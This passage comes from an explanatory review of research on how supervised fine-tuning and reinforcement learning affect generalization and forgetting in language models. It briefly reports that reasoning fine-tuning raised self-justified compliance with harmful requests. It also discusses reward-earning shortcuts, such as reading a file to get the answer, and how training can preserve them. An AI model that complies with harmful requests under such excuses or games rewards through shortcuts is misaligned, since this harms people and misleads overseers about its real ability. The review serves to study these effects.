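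Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, took models that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning, which Chu and colleagues had not used. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had gained little in some other subjects and become worse at following instructions. This matched the earlier findings. But when training continued for eight passes, scores on code, science and instruction-following recovered and ended higher than before fine-tuning.

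Repetition helped more than variety. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a set of difficult science questions, and one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8%. The content of the examples mattered as well. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B after eight passes over different data, in percent:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Code | Science | Following instructions |
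| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The last row is the most surprising because the game, which asks the model to reach a target number from a few given ones, involves no programming or science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. A weaker version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every benchmark, even with the best data.

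SFT on long reasoning also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. The same run that improved Qwen3-14B on new subjects raised the share of its responses to such requests that contained some self-justification, such as "for educational purposes", from 6.3% to 67.3%.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same questions, for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, since the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on the design of the reward.

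*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether earlier comparisons gave SFT enough data. In its experiments, GRPO sampled eight answers to each question, while an SFT dataset often contains one. Hou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which raised its average score on twelve other kinds of task from 33.8 to 43.8. They then fine-tuned the original model on one correct answer to each of the same problems.

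Answers from the model they had just trained by reinforcement learning worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-14B. A mixture with 70% from the first source and 30% from the second was better still, but it remained behind reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues then increased the amount of data in steps:

| What they matched to reinforcement learning | Examples | Result on other tasks |
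| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems with at least one correct answer | about 10,000 | Well below reinforcement learning |
| All correct answers | about 39,000 | Slightly below |
| All answers, including incorrect ones | about 138,000 | About equal |
| All answers, 10% of them from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | Better |

Larger datasets contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and Hou and colleagues think this is why the extra data helped. They used a language model to label the method in each answer and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon.

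This is good evidence that a model can learn from fixed examples what it would otherwise learn from reward. But most of the examples came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning on the same problems, so producing them still required reinforcement learning. The scores on other tasks may also partly reflect how the model formatted its answers. After SFT on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 10%. Scoring that far below chance suggests that the scorer often couldn't extract an answer from the response.

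### Reward, negative examples and on-policy data

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways at once. A reward decides which answers to reinforce, incorrect answers can push the model away from what it did, and the answers come from the model itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the last two with four training methods:

| | Answers from the current model | Fixed answers from elsewhere |
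| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | SFT |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on science questions, using four methods, and measured how much of its other abilities it lost at each level of accuracy. The model lost little with the two methods that trained on-policy, on answers it generated itself, and the results of those two were similar. It lost more with the two offline methods, one of which was SimPO, which trains a model to give a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. Preserving old abilities therefore required on-policy data but not negative examples. Both on-policy methods still used reward, though the one without negative examples used it only to select correct answers.

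The explanation they offer is that many different policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training finds one close to the original model. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

which is zero when two distributions are the same. Suppose the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of a 4. The original model $p$ gives 4 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.2 and 9 a probability of 0.2. If training keeps only correct answers in their original proportions, the new model says 4 with probability 0.75 and 8 with probability 0.25. Its distance from the original is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the SFT labels instead say 8 for every even digit, the distance is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Both models are always right.

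Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the always-correct policy closest to the original model is the one that keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged, and that policy gradients reach the closest always-correct policy under certain conditions. In their experiments with a small network on this digit task, distance from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. (They measured distance in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which predicted forgetting slightly better.) For language models, distance explained 71% of the variation.

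They then worked out which labels would keep the small network closest to the original, and trained it on those by SFT. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning itself. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend on which answers it learns from, and reinforcement learning is one way to get suitable answers.

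Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Taking out the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. They also compared GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare answers within a group. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, where "loss" is the average fall on other tasks:

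| New task | SFT: gain | Loss | REINFORCE: gain | Loss | GRPO: gain | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Group comparison greatly improved how well the model learned arithmetic but barely affected how much it forgot. So one part of a method can improve learning while a different part improves retention.

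One of Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on distance. They fine-tuned models on correct answers sampled once from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that such answers come from the correct policy closest to the original model, yet the fine-tuned models still forgot a lot. Generating new answers before each pass through the data mostly prevented the forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample teaches a model those particular answers, and so narrows its behaviour more than the proof assumes. Chen and colleagues also report that distance from the original model did not always predict forgetting.

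Neither study tested models on changed rules. But if the model could already read the rule before this training, on-policy data may explain much of what Chu and colleagues found. The evidence on negative examples is also limited to retention. Hou and colleagues trained the model to imitate about 98,000 incorrect answers, which is the opposite of what GRPO does with them. The model's results on other tasks improved. They suggest that many of these answers contained correct steps.

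### Supervised training close to the model's own answers

If on-policy data is what matters, supervised training should be able to use it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, arrive at such a method by simplifying GRPO. They remove the penalty for moving away from the original model and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They also set the reward to 1 for a correct answer within a length limit and 0 for anything else. What remains is a short loop:

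1. The current model writes several answers to each question.
2. A program discards those that are wrong or too long.
3. The model trains on the rest by ordinary likelihood.
4. The updated model writes new answers, and the loop repeats.

On five mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 59.0% to 59.9%, while its average response shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186. A larger model's accuracy fell by half a point, and its responses became about 70% shorter. A simple method can therefore make reasoning much shorter with little or no loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the models could handle changed rules, kept their old abilities or used the input.

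The loop can't learn from a question the model never answers correctly. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using the model as its own teacher. The student copy answers a question without help. The teacher copy receives the same question along with an expert's solution, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As in DAgger, the student gets guidance on its own attempts. But because the teacher has the solution, it may assign high probability to a step the student has no grounds for, like the expert who knew which box held the prize. This matters less in mathematics, where the question contains everything needed to work out the answer.

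Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, rewrite the expert's answers before training instead. Their target is the original model's own distribution $p$, restricted to the set $C$ of acceptable answers:

$$p_C(y) \propto p(y)\,\mathbf{1}(y \in C)$$

For a mathematics problem, an acceptable answer uses information from the expert's solution and reaches the right result. The model may almost never write one unaided, so the method starts from the expert's answer and changes it gradually. At each step, it proposes a rewrite $y'$ of the current answer $y$ and accepts it with probability

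$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')\,\kappa(y\mid y')}{p(y)\,\kappa(y'\mid y)}\right\}.$$

Here $\kappa(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$, and the method never accepts a rewrite outside $C$. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the method always accepts a rewrite that is ten times as probable under the model as the current text, and accepts the reverse change 10% of the time. Karan and colleagues prove that no step moves the distribution of answers further from the original model. In practice, they work through each answer in blocks, because rewriting the whole text each time would take too long.

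The next step is ordinary SFT on the rewritten answers. On chemistry problems, this gave higher accuracy and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than either self-distillation or SFT on the original answers. The model never had to find a correct answer by itself, which suggests that training can keep the benefits of on-policy data without relying on exploration.

### Changes inside the network

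Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference in the models' internal activity. They trained the same original model by SFT and by reinforcement learning on the same dataset, then compared all three networks in these steps:

1. They recorded the internal activations of the three models on the same text.
2. They trained a further network, called a sparse crosscoder, to describe these activations using a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
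3. For each feature, they compared how much it contributes to reconstructing each model's activations. If the contributions are 1 for the original model, 8 for the SFT model and 1 for the other, 80% of the feature belongs to the SFT model.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many features of its own, which then changed little. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout training and kept most of the original features. This fits the evidence that on-policy training stays close to the original model.

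To look for a cause, Shi and colleagues chose questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They found features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on these questions, and kept those that appeared in every task. Switching these features off made the reinforcement learning model worse, and strengthening them in the original model made it better, even on tasks they hadn't used to find the features.

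The features therefore affect performance, but the experiment doesn't show which part of reinforcement learning strengthened them, because the two training methods differed in both reward and the source of the answers. The models' scores also reflect both newly learned abilities and ones they already had. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after reinforcement learning, so the gap between the methods came entirely from forgetting. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 20.1% to 50.5% with reinforcement learning. However, each question has five options, so the model's first score was no better than guessing, and it may have improved partly by learning to give its answers in the right format.

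### Old shortcuts can survive too

Staying close to the original model preserves its shortcuts as well as its abilities. If a spurious program starts out 100 times as probable as the correct one, as in the earlier example, the policy closest to the original that always earns the reward keeps that ratio. On-policy SFT and the sampling method of Karan and colleagues also tend to preserve shortcuts, unless their test for acceptable answers excludes the spurious program.

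A length limit can strengthen a shortcut. In the earlier example, a model that opened a file always answered correctly, and one that guessed was right 75% of the time. If the limit removes half the answers that use the file but none of the correct guesses, 50% of the answers that use the file pass the filter, compared with 75% of the guesses. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of opening the file by 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The shorter answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were about as accurate as the long ones, but accuracy alone can't rule out a similar shift toward a shortcut.

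Expert demonstrations have an advantage here. If someone writes the correct program for each example, SFT trains the model only on those programs from the start, however unlikely the model was to produce them. This moves the model far from its original behaviour and puts its other abilities at risk, but replacing an established shortcut may require such a large change.
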